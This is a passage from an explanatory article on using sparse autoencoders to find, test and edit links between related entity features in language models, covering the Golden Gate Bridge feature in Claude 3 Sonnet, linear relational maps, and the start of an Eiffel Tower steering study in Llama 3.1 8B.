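# Finding, Testing and Editing Links Between Related Entities in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders

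## What a link between features is, and how sparse autoencoders find features

Large language models are neural networks that predict how a text continues. In training they learn many facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but these facts are spread across billions of numerical weights with no index. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few "features" out of many thousands or millions. People can often recognise a single concept in a feature, such as a city, a building or a kind of programming error.

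*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied the method to a small, single-layer model. Eight months later, the same group at Anthropic had scaled it up to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) extracted millions of features from that model, including features for countries, cities and famous people. Once researchers have found features for Paris and the Eiffel Tower, they can ask how the two connect, whether the model uses the connection when it answers a question, and whether changing the features would change the fact in the model.

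Enthusiasm for SAEs has cooled somewhat since then. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations, one with 113 classification tasks and the other with 500 concepts. Simple baselines matched or beat SAEs at detecting concepts the researcher had named in advance, and prompting beat SAEs at making a model write about such concepts. They think SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody had specified. The Paris question falls between working with named concepts and finding unspecified ones, because the researcher knows both concepts beforehand but doesn't know what connects them inside the model.

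### From a fact to a vector

A fact is usually written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) collected more than 10,000 facts in this form, covering 47 relations, in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. A triple has a direction. "The Eiffel Tower is in" has one right continuation, while "A famous landmark in Paris is" has dozens, so evidence that a model recalls the city when given the tower doesn't show that it does the reverse.

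A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of *d* numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from them and adds it back in. The residual stream is the running sum for each token. Inside a layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

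Earlier work, which Hernandez and colleagues build on, suggests that a model recalls a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, in two stages. First, the early and middle layers add information about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name, so that by about halfway through the model the vector at "Tower" already holds the main facts about the Eiffel Tower. Later layers then retrieve the fact needed to complete the sentence. Hernandez and colleagues tried to replace the retrieval stage with a single linear formula per relation, object ≈ *W* · subject + *b*. For 48% of their relations, the formula gave the model's own answer for most subjects. For others, such as the CEO of a company, it did poorly even on facts that the model itself completed correctly. They used no SAE, but their result suggests that a model may store two similar-looking kinds of fact in different ways,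 so an SAE method that finds the link for one relation could miss it for another.

No published study appears to use city-to-landmark pairs as its dataset. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) comes close with landmark-to-country facts. Its entry for the Sydney Opera House has Australia as the answer and lists Sydney only among the building's other attributes. Peng and colleagues mention a detection task in which a classifier decides whether an entity is in New York City, but this task covers only one city.

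### The autoencoder

Take *x*, the residual-stream vector of one token at one layer. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes an activation for each feature *i*:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a vector of learned weights, cᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The feature is "active" on the token if the result is above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the active features:

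x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed vector of the same length as *x*, the feature's decoder direction, and *b* is a constant vector. Whatever the token, a feature always contributes the same direction and only the amount varies. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with feature activity. Templeton and colleagues used this version. They included the length of dᵢ because an SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by making its activations tiny and its decoder vectors long. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, raising λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Many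 newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *K* largest activations on each token.

An SAE normally has far more features than *x* has numbers. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a block of 512 neurons. SAEs are made this large because of the superposition hypothesis, which is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. Concepts stored this way interfere with each other a little, which is tolerable as long as few of them are present at once. An SAE with only 512 features would have to lump many of these concepts together.

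The encoder has to determine 131,072 unknown numbers from 512 known ones. This can't be done in general, but if nearly all the unknowns are zero, the few that remain may be recoverable. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, so fewer features are in use than its size suggests.

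Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful algorithms for this kind of problem. They preferred the SAE partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features from the activations that the language model itself cannot use. The SAE seemed safer because it has about the same structure as one of the model's own MLP blocks. However, its loss does not depend on what the later layers do with *x*, so a feature can describe the activations very well and still play no part in the model's answer. For the same reason, a feature's effects on the output can serve as an independent check on it. Bricken and colleagues took no side on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

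### Reading a feature

The features of a trained SAE are numbered but not named. The most common way to find out what a feature stands for is to run a lot of text through the model and collect the passages where the feature is most active. For one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, these passages include ones about the pyramids, the Alamo, the Louvre and the San Diego Zoo. Templeton and colleagues therefore describe it as a feature for monuments and popular tourist attractions. It is also active on mentions of the Eiffel Tower.

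A second method describes a feature by the output tokens it promotes. Because all layers add to the same residual stream, one can multiply the feature's decoder direction by the vector the model uses to score each output token, then list the tokens whose scores the feature raises most. In an example from Shu and colleagues, the two methods agree, as the top passage is about starch and cooking and the promoted tokens include "food", "Foods" and "FOOD". The methods can also disagree, because the first identifies what activates a feature and the second identifies how the feature affects the output. Shu and colleagues report that, in recent work, output-based descriptions were more promising for controlling what a model writes.

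Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so a language model writes the labels. In the basic method Peng and colleagues describe, the labelling model receives texts on which the feature is strongly active and texts on which it is weakly active, and names what the first group has in common. To score the label, a language model then marks which texts in a set contain the named concept, and the researcher measures how well these marks agree with the feature's real activations.

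Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about a thousand activations of each of four features, including the tourist-attraction feature, matched the feature's description. The strong activations matched very well, but the researchers had chosen these four features because they were easy to interpret. The check also shows only that the concept is present when the feature is active, not whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present.

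That second property often fails. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the sparsity penalty. In feature splitting, one concept is divided among several features, as when "mathematics" is replaced by "algebra" and "geometry", and larger SAEs often divide it further. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific feature already carries its information. For example, a "starts with S" feature is inactive on the word "short" because the feature for "short" also encodes the first letter. Similarly, an "Eiffel Tower" feature could include part of the Paris direction while the "Paris" feature is inactive.

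### Three kinds of link

Suppose an SAE has learned readable features for places. The claim that it "links" Paris and the Eiffel Tower can mean three different things, each of which needs different evidence.

A link between two entities can mean a shared feature, a single feature that activates on both. To show that Paris and the Eiffel Tower share a feature, a researcher needs texts that mention Paris without the tower and texts that mention the tower without Paris. If both names appear in the same text, attention may have carried one name over to the other's token. The researcher also needs to test the feature on other entities. The tourist-attraction feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active on the Eiffel Tower, but also on the Tower of Pisa, the Golden Gate Bridge and the Sistine Chapel, so it cannot by itself identify which city any of them is in. A feature that encodes the fact that the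 Eiffel Tower is in Paris would have to be active on Paris and the Eiffel Tower and inactive on London and the Tower of Pisa.

A statistical link holds between two separate features that lie close together in decoder space or tend to activate together. For closeness the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two decoder directions. For joint activation, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, count the sentences in which each feature passes a threshold and compute the Jaccard index:

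J = n(both) / (n(first) + n(second) − n(both))

As a made-up example, if the "Paris" feature is active in 60 sentences, the "Eiffel Tower" feature in 20, and both in 16, then J = 16 / 64 = 0.25. The index is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show that "Paris" is active in 80% of the sentences where "Eiffel Tower" is active, while "Eiffel Tower" is active in only 27% of the sentences where "Paris" is.

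Such counts depend a good deal on the unit of text and on which features are included. Features that never activate in the same sentence may still activate in the same chapter, and Winnicki and colleagues built separate graphs for sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters. They worked with a biology textbook and first screened out features for punctuation, formatting and general textbook prose, using a history and a geology textbook for contrast. Without such a filter, features that are active nearly everywhere would appear linked to everything. A high index may also reflect the texts more than the model. Travel writing mentions Paris and the Eiffel Tower together, so their features will activate together whether or not the model ever uses one to arrive at the other.

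A causal link exists if changing one feature changes a second feature, or the output, in the predicted way. This takes an intervention: change the first feature while the model runs and measure what happens downstream. The measurement should be specific to the fact. Chanin and colleagues, who tested whether models could name the first letter of a word, took the logit of the correct letter and subtracted the average logit of all the wrong ones. The counterpart here would be

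m = logit(Paris) − average logit(other cities)

If *m* falls after the intervention, the feature was favouring Paris over its rivals. The logit of Paris alone would not show this, because it would also fall if the feature merely promoted city names in general. Since any large disturbance can change a model's answer, it also helps to repeat the intervention on a feature of similar strength that should be irrelevant.

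Winnicki and colleagues build a second graph that comes closer to describing the model's mechanism. It connects features at one layer to features at the next through a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce a computation between layers. Each edge combines evidence that the earlier feature, a transcoder unit and the later feature are all active on a given sentence. Unlike co-occurrence alone, this identifies a path through which the earlier feature could influence the later one, but it is weaker evidence than switching off the earlier feature and seeing the later one's activation drop.

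None of the three kinds of link identifies the relation between two entities. A strong link between "Paris" and "Eiffel Tower" fits "is located in" and "is a symbol of" equally well. Winnicki and colleagues use the sentences that support each edge to label it automatically with relation phrases. Another way to identify the relation is to ask for the tower's city in one prompt and its architect in another, then check whether the effect appears only in the first.

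### Changing a feature, with numbers

Researchers intervene on features in three basic ways. Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero. Adding a direction adds a fixed amount of the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream. Clamping sets the activation to a chosen value. Raising a feature by adding its direction or clamping it is called steering.

An invented example shows how they differ. Let the residual stream have just three dimensions, and let the SAE have a "Paris" feature with direction (1, 0, 0) and a "landmark" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The directions overlap, with a cosine of 0.6. On the last token of "The Eiffel Tower" the true activation is (12, 8, 1). The encoder gives "Paris" a value of 5 and "landmark" a value of 10, and with the constant *b* at zero the decoder rebuilds

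5 × (1, 0, 0) + 10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (11, 8, 0)

which leaves a reconstruction error of (1, 0, 1). Assume finally that the rest of the model is very simple and uses the first number of the vector as its score for the answer "Paris". To intervene, the researcher takes the true activation and adds the change in the feature's value times its direction. The error stays in place.

| Intervention | "Paris" value | "Landmark" value | Resulting vector | Score for "Paris" |
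|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | (12, 8, 1) | 12 |
| Ablate "Paris" | 0 | 10 | (7, 8, 1) | 7 |
| Ablate "landmark" | 5 | 0 | (6, 0, 1) | 6 |
| Add 4 × the "Paris" direction | 9 | 10 | (16, 8, 1) | 16 |
| Clamp "Paris" at 20 | 20 | 10 | (27, 8, 1) | 27 |

Adding changes the "Paris" feature by a fixed amount, while clamping sets it to a fixed value, but on this one token they appear to differ only in strength. On a token where the feature starts at zero, adding brings it to 4, and clamping brings it to 20 again.

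Ablating "Paris" removes less than half of the score. Of the 7 that remain, 6 come from the overlap with "landmark" and 1 from the reconstruction error. Ablating "landmark" lowers the score more than ablating "Paris" does, which would be hard to guess from the labels. The clamped run changes the score the most but is the least informative about ordinary behaviour. Forcing "Paris" to four times its natural value raises the score to 27, whereas the feature contributes 5 on the unedited token.

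A researcher who edits features must also decide whether to keep the error. Chanin and colleagues keep it, as in the table. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that removes it, in which the researcher edits the features, runs the decoder and replaces the original activation with the reconstruction. In the example, this replacement lowers the score from 12 to 11 even with no edit. Experiments that use this procedure should therefore compare the edited run with an unedited reconstruction. Otherwise, the effect of removing the error will look like an effect of the feature.

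Keeping the error avoids that confusion, but feature edits then can't change anything the error contains. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% outside the features. *RAVEL* (2024), a comparison of interpretability methods, includes an SAE with 16,384 features for the 4,096-number activations of Llama 2 7B, and warns that the larger the reconstruction loss, the less faithful the method is to the model. If the connection between a little-known landmark and its city is entirely in the error, ablating every relevant feature will change nothing, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the connection.

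The share of variance also doesn't determine how much of a link is missing. In the example, the error has two equal parts, a 1 in the first position and a 1 in the third, but only the first affects the score for "Paris", which it raises.

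## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and its neighbours in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known landmark feature is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton and colleagues described in May 2024. It comes from the largest of their three SAEs, which has about 34 million features and decomposes activity halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Most of their experiments with the feature concern only the bridge, but they also examined nearby features, several of which are for other places in and around San Francisco.

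### Finding and testing the feature

To find the feature, Templeton and colleagues ran short prompts through the model and looked up the features that were most active on a chosen token. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The next four, none of which was for San Francisco, were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

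A picture of the bridge gave a different list. Some features are active on almost any picture, so the researchers discarded those that were also active on an image of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature came first again, but the next two were active on descriptions of San Francisco and on San Francisco phone numbers. The model had apparently linked the landmark to the city, which nobody had named. This is closer to a real link than anything in the text example, but it was a single picture, and other parts of the city may have been visible in it. The bridge feature responded to the picture even though the researchers had trained the SAE only on text.

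In text, the feature's strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge. Its weaker ones included similar bridges, monuments and other San Francisco landmarks, and Claude 3 Opus rated these weak activations as poorer matches for the label. Templeton and colleagues offered several explanations, including that the model might be less confident the bridge is the topic, or that the SAE might have failed to separate the bridge from related concepts. So if the feature is weakly active on Alcatraz, the model may associate the two places, or their directions may just overlap.

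The researchers found it harder to test whether the feature is active every time the bridge comes up, and they made only a basic check. They took the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features on every sentence. However, an encyclopedia's opening sentence is about the easiest case, and a passage that describes the bridge without naming it would be a better test.

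They then clamped the feature at every token to ten times the highest value it had reached on the SAE's training data, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had labelled the feature from the texts that activate it, so its effect in a conversation where it would normally be inactive is good independent support for the label. The effect is much weaker evidence about how the model recalls facts, because the clamped value was so unnatural. One striking conversation is also little evidence of how reliably clamping steers a model.

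Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a feature outside its normal range to get interesting behaviour, but values around a hundred times its maximum typically produced nonsense. They suspected that extreme values were necessary because they were changing one feature at a time, when several related features would normally be active together. If that's right, the bridge feature is usually active alongside related features, and its neighbours are a natural place to look for them.

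### The neighbourhood

A feature's neighbours are the features whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity with its own:

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = (dᵢ · dⱼ) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 above or below zero, so a cosine of 0.3 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

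Close to the bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, the park beside the bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and nearby Solano County were further away, and those for tourist destinations in other countries, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, were further still. The neighbourhood also included a group of features for earthquakes. Templeton and colleagues mention no features for people in it. They concluded that the distance between decoder directions roughly follows how related the concepts are.

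Places can be related to the bridge in several ways. Alcatraz is in the same city, attracts the same tourists and appears in the same guidebooks. Skye is also a tourist destination, while Solano County is related mainly by region. Cosine similarity combines these relations into one number, so it can't identify how two places are related.

The neighbourhood also depends on the size of the SAE. The smallest SAE, with about 1 million features, had one San Francisco feature, which split into two in the 4-million-feature SAE and eleven in the 34-million-feature SAE. The earthquake features appeared only in the two larger SAEs. In the largest SAE, the cosine between the bridge feature and a San Francisco feature therefore depends on which of the eleven is chosen, and reporting only the closest would exaggerate the link.

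Some concepts have no feature of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Common concepts were much more likely to have one. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with around a billion working features, and their largest had about 12 million. An obscure landmark may therefore have no feature, and so no neighbours to inspect, even if the model can give its exact location. A combination of features may still represent the information. In their example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

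### Why features end up close

Two concepts can end up close together simply because people write about them together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, demonstrate this with a network far simpler than a language model. Its input is a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia, with no information about their order. The network compresses this list into a much smaller set of numbers and then tries to restore it. It has a direction wᵢ for each word, and its estimate of whether word *i* was present is

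ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if the word was present and 0 if it wasn't. The sum in the middle is interference from all the other words. On the usual account of superposition, interference is noise, and a network limits it by keeping directions nearly at right angles and letting the ReLU remove what remains. Prieto and colleagues show that it can also help. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passages, so if their directions partly overlap, the presence of "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", and usually the raised estimate is correct.

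The network relied heavily on surrounding words to restore words about the Beatles. It could barely restore "Beatles" when given that word alone, but it did much better in real passages, where the surrounding words supplied the missing evidence. This context improved the result in 81% of the test passages that contained the word. Words with related meanings formed clusters when the network had only 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights, as it often does for language models.

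The network's only task is to restore lists of words, so it never has to answer a question about the Beatles. Overlapping directions are just an efficient way to store words that tend to appear together. A language model could likewise place the bridge near Alcatraz because many travel articles mention both. This nearness still has an effect, since "December" helps to restore "Christmas". But the effect depends only on how often the words appear together, not on how December and Christmas are related.

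Prieto and colleagues describe their set-up as intentionally simple, so it shows that co-occurrence can produce nearness, but not that it did so in Claude 3 Sonnet. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence from a real model in *The Geometry of Concepts*, which studies an SAE with about 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, counted which features were active within the same 256-token blocks, and grouped the features from these counts alone. The groups also tended to occupy different regions of decoder space, and the match between groups and regions was 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled groups. This rules out chance, but the groups were extremely broad, with one for code and mathematics and others for short dialogue and for scientific papers, so they can't explain why one particular landmark is close to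 one particular city.

The SAE can also make two features closer than the model's own representations are. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) examines SAEs that allow the wrong number of active features per token. When two features occur together, such an SAE can mix part of one into the other, and the paper proves that mixing a common component into several features raises the average cosine similarity between them. The bridge and Alcatraz features might each have picked up some of the San Francisco direction this way, even if the model represents the two places far apart. One check would be to retrain the SAE with a different number of active features per token and see whether the two features remain close.

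Two places can also have similar representations because a model uses their locations. In a second experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the compass direction from one large American city to another, such as north-west from Denver to Seattle. Every pair appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than any others. The network still arranged the cities like a map, and a linear formula recovered the coordinates of cities that the researchers had held back. Removing the coordinates from the network's representation reduced its accuracy from 98% to 22%, while removing nearly everything except the coordinates left it at 93%. The cities are close in this network because it uses their locations. In a language model, a high cosine between two places could come from this or from co-occurrence.

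In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) looked for location features in Mistral 7B. They gave the model about 20,000 place names from the United Kingdom, Italy and four American states, each followed by its country, province or state. They averaged the middle-layer activations over each prompt, trained an SAE on these averages, and plotted the value of each feature at the places' real coordinates. They used Moran's I, a standard statistic, to measure whether nearby places had similar values. One feature was high throughout southern Italy, although the prompts named only individual provinces. Another was high in both north-east Italy and north-west England, and a third picked out large cities such as New York, London and Milan.

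Only 67 of the 32,768 features had a clear geographical pattern. De Sabbata and colleagues take this as a sign that geographical information is sparse and diffuse in the model, but the count is hard to interpret without knowing how many features were in use. In their SAE, 99.53% of features were zero for every place. That leaves about 154 that were ever active, and 67 is more than 40% of those. The SAE had more features than there were place names to train it on, so it isn't surprising that most went unused. The maps are good evidence that some features follow geography, but they involve no intervention, so they don't show whether the model uses these features to locate anything.

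If a model represents location as a continuous quantity, comparing individual features may be the wrong approach. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that vary smoothly, such as temperature, age and colour. SAEs often spread such a concept over many features, each covering part of its range, and similarity between their directions didn't always show which features belonged together. The researchers instead looked for features that activate together more or less often than chance would predict. The features that jointly encode the bridge's location might therefore include some that aren't among the Golden Gate Bridge feature's nearest neighbours.

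### Comparing nearness with ablation

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) checked cosines against the effects of ablation. They used Pythia-160M, a very small model, and trained SAEs on the residual stream before and after one layer and on the output of that layer's MLP. They searched for triples in which an earlier residual feature and an MLP feature together predicted a later residual feature. For each triple, they ablated the MLP feature and called the effect strong if the later feature changed by at least two of its own standard deviations.

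About 14.5% of all the triples had a strong effect, compared with 70.2% of those where the MLP feature and the later feature had a cosine of at least 0.7. A high cosine was therefore a useful clue, but relying on it missed most of the causal links. In 88% of the strong triples, neither the MLP feature nor the earlier residual feature had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the later feature. A cut-off of 0.4 still missed 62%. In a partial check on the larger Gemma 3 4B, covering only the 30,000 top-ranked triples, the 0.7 cut-off missed 53.6% of the strong ones.

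Part of the success at high cosines is close to automatic, because ablating an MLP feature removes its direction from the residual stream and so weakens any later feature that points the same way. Removing either the bridge or the Alcatraz feature could likewise take away some of the other's direction, whether or not the model ever goes from Alcatraz to the bridge when it recalls a fact. Conversely, a landmark feature might activate a city feature through an MLP while the two are almost at right angles, and a search among nearest neighbours would miss this link. The exact percentages don't carry over to Claude 3 Sonnet, since Droste and colleagues compared features across layers and Templeton and colleagues compared features within one SAE.

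The cosine also compares only decoder directions, while the encoder determines whether a feature activates. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn the right decoder direction for a concept while the encoder almost never selects that feature, because other features outcompete it. Such a feature would match well by cosine but do almost nothing when the model runs. Across the two SAEs in that audit, the correlation between cosine and the specificity of an ablation's effect was 0.657, so cosine was informative there too but could not replace the ablation.

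### Is there a constant direction from city to landmark?

The difference between two vectors holds more information than their cosine. In older word models, researchers noticed that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen", as if royalty and gender each had a constant direction. If the landmark relation worked this way, there would be a single vector *r* such that

Eiffel Tower − Paris ≈ Golden Gate Bridge − San Francisco ≈ *r*

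The four features would then form a parallelogram, and adding *r* to any city would lead to its landmark.

This can't be exactly true, because cities have more than one landmark. If the Louvre minus Paris also equalled *r*, the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower would be the same vector. At best, *r* could contain what landmarks share, such as being famous and attracting tourists, and the rest of each difference would be specific to the landmark. Countries and capitals are a more promising case, since nearly every country has just one capital.

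Li and colleagues searched for such parallelograms among SAE features. They computed the difference between every pair of features and clustered the results, since pairs with the same relation should have similar differences. They also allowed trapezoids, in which the differences point the same way but have different lengths. The search found mostly noise.

To find out why, the researchers turned from SAE features to Gemma 2 2B's own activations on word pairs with known relations. One problem was that the activations also encoded properties irrelevant to the relation, especially word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern", and this alone was enough to distort the shape. They removed the irrelevant directions with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that vary most between relations relative to the variation within each one. The vectors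 from Austria to Vienna and from Switzerland to Bern were then nearly parallel.

The abstract of *The Geometry of Concepts* presents parallelograms and trapezoids as a structure found among SAE features. This evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because the clean example comes from the model's activations rather than from SAE features. The method also requires knowing which pairs share a relation in order to choose what to discard, so it can clarify a known relation but can't discover an unknown one. With many dimensions and few examples, it may also make the examples fit the pattern better than new pairs would, so pairs left out of the fitting would be a fairer test. Neither logic nor much evidence supports a constant direction for city and landmark features.

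### One linear map per relation

Hernandez and colleagues used the more flexible formula from the previous section, object ≈ *W* · subject + *b*, with a separate matrix *W* for each relation. A matrix can discard the directions in which the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower differ and map both to Paris, which adding a constant vector cannot do.

They derived the matrix from the model itself. Let F(s) be the model's computation from the subject's vector to the final vector, where the answer appears. Close to a known subject s₀, this computation is approximately linear:

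F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

Here *W* contains the derivatives of F, which give how much each output number changes when an input number changes slightly. The researchers averaged *W* and *b* over eight examples of a relation. They multiplied *W* by a constant greater than one, because the derivatives underestimated how far the output would move. They tried the formula on new subjects and counted how often its top token matched the model's, a score they call faithfulness.

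In GPT-J, the main model they tested, almost half of the 47 relations scored over 60%. In every category of relation, the formula beat a constant shift from subject to object, which is further evidence against a single direction per relation. The formula did much worse when they applied it to the subject's initial vector, before the early layers had added any facts, so it evidently depends on information those layers add.

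The data include landmarks. Hernandez and colleagues give the Space Needle's location in Seattle as an example, and the Rényi Institute's *Our work on how LLMs store relations selected as NeurIPS Spotlight paper*, about a follow-up study, mentions a relation from landmarks to countries. But results varied so widely between relations that the overall results can't be read as a score for landmarks.

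A landmark-to-city map might also well do worse than a landmark-to-country map in the same model, because there are many thousands of cities but only about 200 countries. On the website for *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer LMs*, Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2024) note that most of the relations that a linear map approximated poorly had people or companies as answers. They think the range of possible answers is too large for the model to encode in a single state.

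A high score for cities would also need careful interpretation, because faithfulness compares only the first token of the answer. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of "Bill Gates" and "Bill of Rights", which this test can't tell apart. If a model splits "San Francisco" and "San Diego" after "San", a map that puts the Golden Gate Bridge in San Diego would be scored as correct. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) points out that scores can also be inflated when the model and the map both keep giving the same default answer. If both answered "Paris" for every unfamiliar monument, they would agree perfectly without retrieving anything about the monuments.

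Even a faithful map may not represent the relation it was fitted to. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, researchers applied each relation's map to the subjects of all the other relations and found that the maps extracted broad properties. For instance, the maps for the country of a capital city and the country of a food both extracted something like "country of X". The Rényi Institute puts the landmark relation in the same group. So a map that takes the Eiffel Tower to France shows that France can be read from the tower's vector, but the same map might also take a French cheese to France.

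*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) proposes that a relation is more linear when the early and middle layers have already added the relevant information to the subject's vector, which would explain why some relations fit so much better than others. A measure of this enrichment predicted faithfulness across relations in all seven models tested, even after controlling for how many subjects had the same answer and how common the answer's token was. The paper also cites findings that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the relation, so a score for landmarks would hold only for the set-up in which it was measured.

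Agreement between the map and the model is still only a match between outputs, so Hernandez and colleagues added an intervention. They ran the map backwards to find the change in the subject that should produce a different answer:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Here *o* is the vector for the current answer and *o′* the vector for the new one. In one example, the researchers try to change the model's answer for Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar. They take the guitar vector from a prompt about Cat Stevens, compute Δs and add it to the vector for Miles Davis. The edit succeeds only if "guitar" becomes the model's top answer. In practice they use an approximate inverse that keeps only the most important directions of *W*, because an exact inverse would let the unimportant ones dominate the edit. The same procedure could test the link between the Space Needle and its city, using Paris as the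 new answer, without needing a feature for either the landmark or the city.

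## The Eiffel Tower feature in Llama 3.1 8B

Claude 3 Sonnet isn't public, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Golden Gate Bridge experiments on it. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to get the same effect from an open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. He wanted a chatbot that brings up the Eiffel Tower whatever the user asks. The experiment is therefore about control more than stored facts, but unlike the bridge experiment, it measures how reliably steering works over hundreds of prompts.

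### Choosing the feature

Other researchers had trained SAEs on seven of the model's 32 layers. The features are on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can search for features by label and try steering with them. Louapre found 19 candidates there: six in layer 3, three in layer 7, eight spread over layers 11, 15, 19 and 23, and two in layer 27. He looked at the texts on which each feature was most active and kept only features unambiguously about the Eiffel Tower. He discarded any that seemed to be about Paris, towers or famous landmarks in general, along with features for word fragments such as "iff".

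This selection makes sense for building a chatbot obsessed with the Eiffel Tower, but it discards most of the evidence needed to find a link between the tower and Paris. Louapre would probably have taken a feature active on both for a Paris feature and rejected it. The 19 remaining features therefore can't establish whether the model has a shared feature. They also include no separate Paris feature to compare with the tower's, so they can't be used to test for a statistical link either. The features he rejected would be a better starting point for studying the link.

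Louapre concentrated on the model's middle layers. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular input words, and features in late layers tend to respond to words the model is about to write, so researchers usually look for more abstract concepts in between. Layer 15 had one clear Eiffel Tower feature, number 21576. It is active on 0.007% of tokens, or about one in 14,000, and its highest recorded activation is 4.77.

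The texts that activate this feature most strongly are mostly travel writing. One describes a visit to the tower and the Louvre, and another describes a walk that crosses the Pont des Arts and ends at the tower. These texts clearly show that mentions of the Eiffel Tower activate the feature strongly. But nearly all of them are set in Paris, so we can't tell from them whether the feature responds only to the tower or also, perhaps more weakly, to passages about Paris that don't mention it.

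In these texts the activation peaks on "el", the last of the three tokens ("E", "iff", "el") into which Llama splits "Eiffel". Llama processes text from left to right, so it has not yet processed "Tower" at that point. Recall seems to draw on the last token of a subject's name, here "Tower", where feature 21576 may be weaker or inactive. Measuring the feature on that token, and on the name of the engineer Gustave Eiffel, would help show whether it represents the building or just the word "Eiffel".

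The top ten tokens that the feature promotes directly include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage" but not "Paris" or "Eiffel", so they don't help explain what the feature represents. If steering with this feature makes the model write about the tower, later layers probably produce most of that effect.

### Scoring a steered answer

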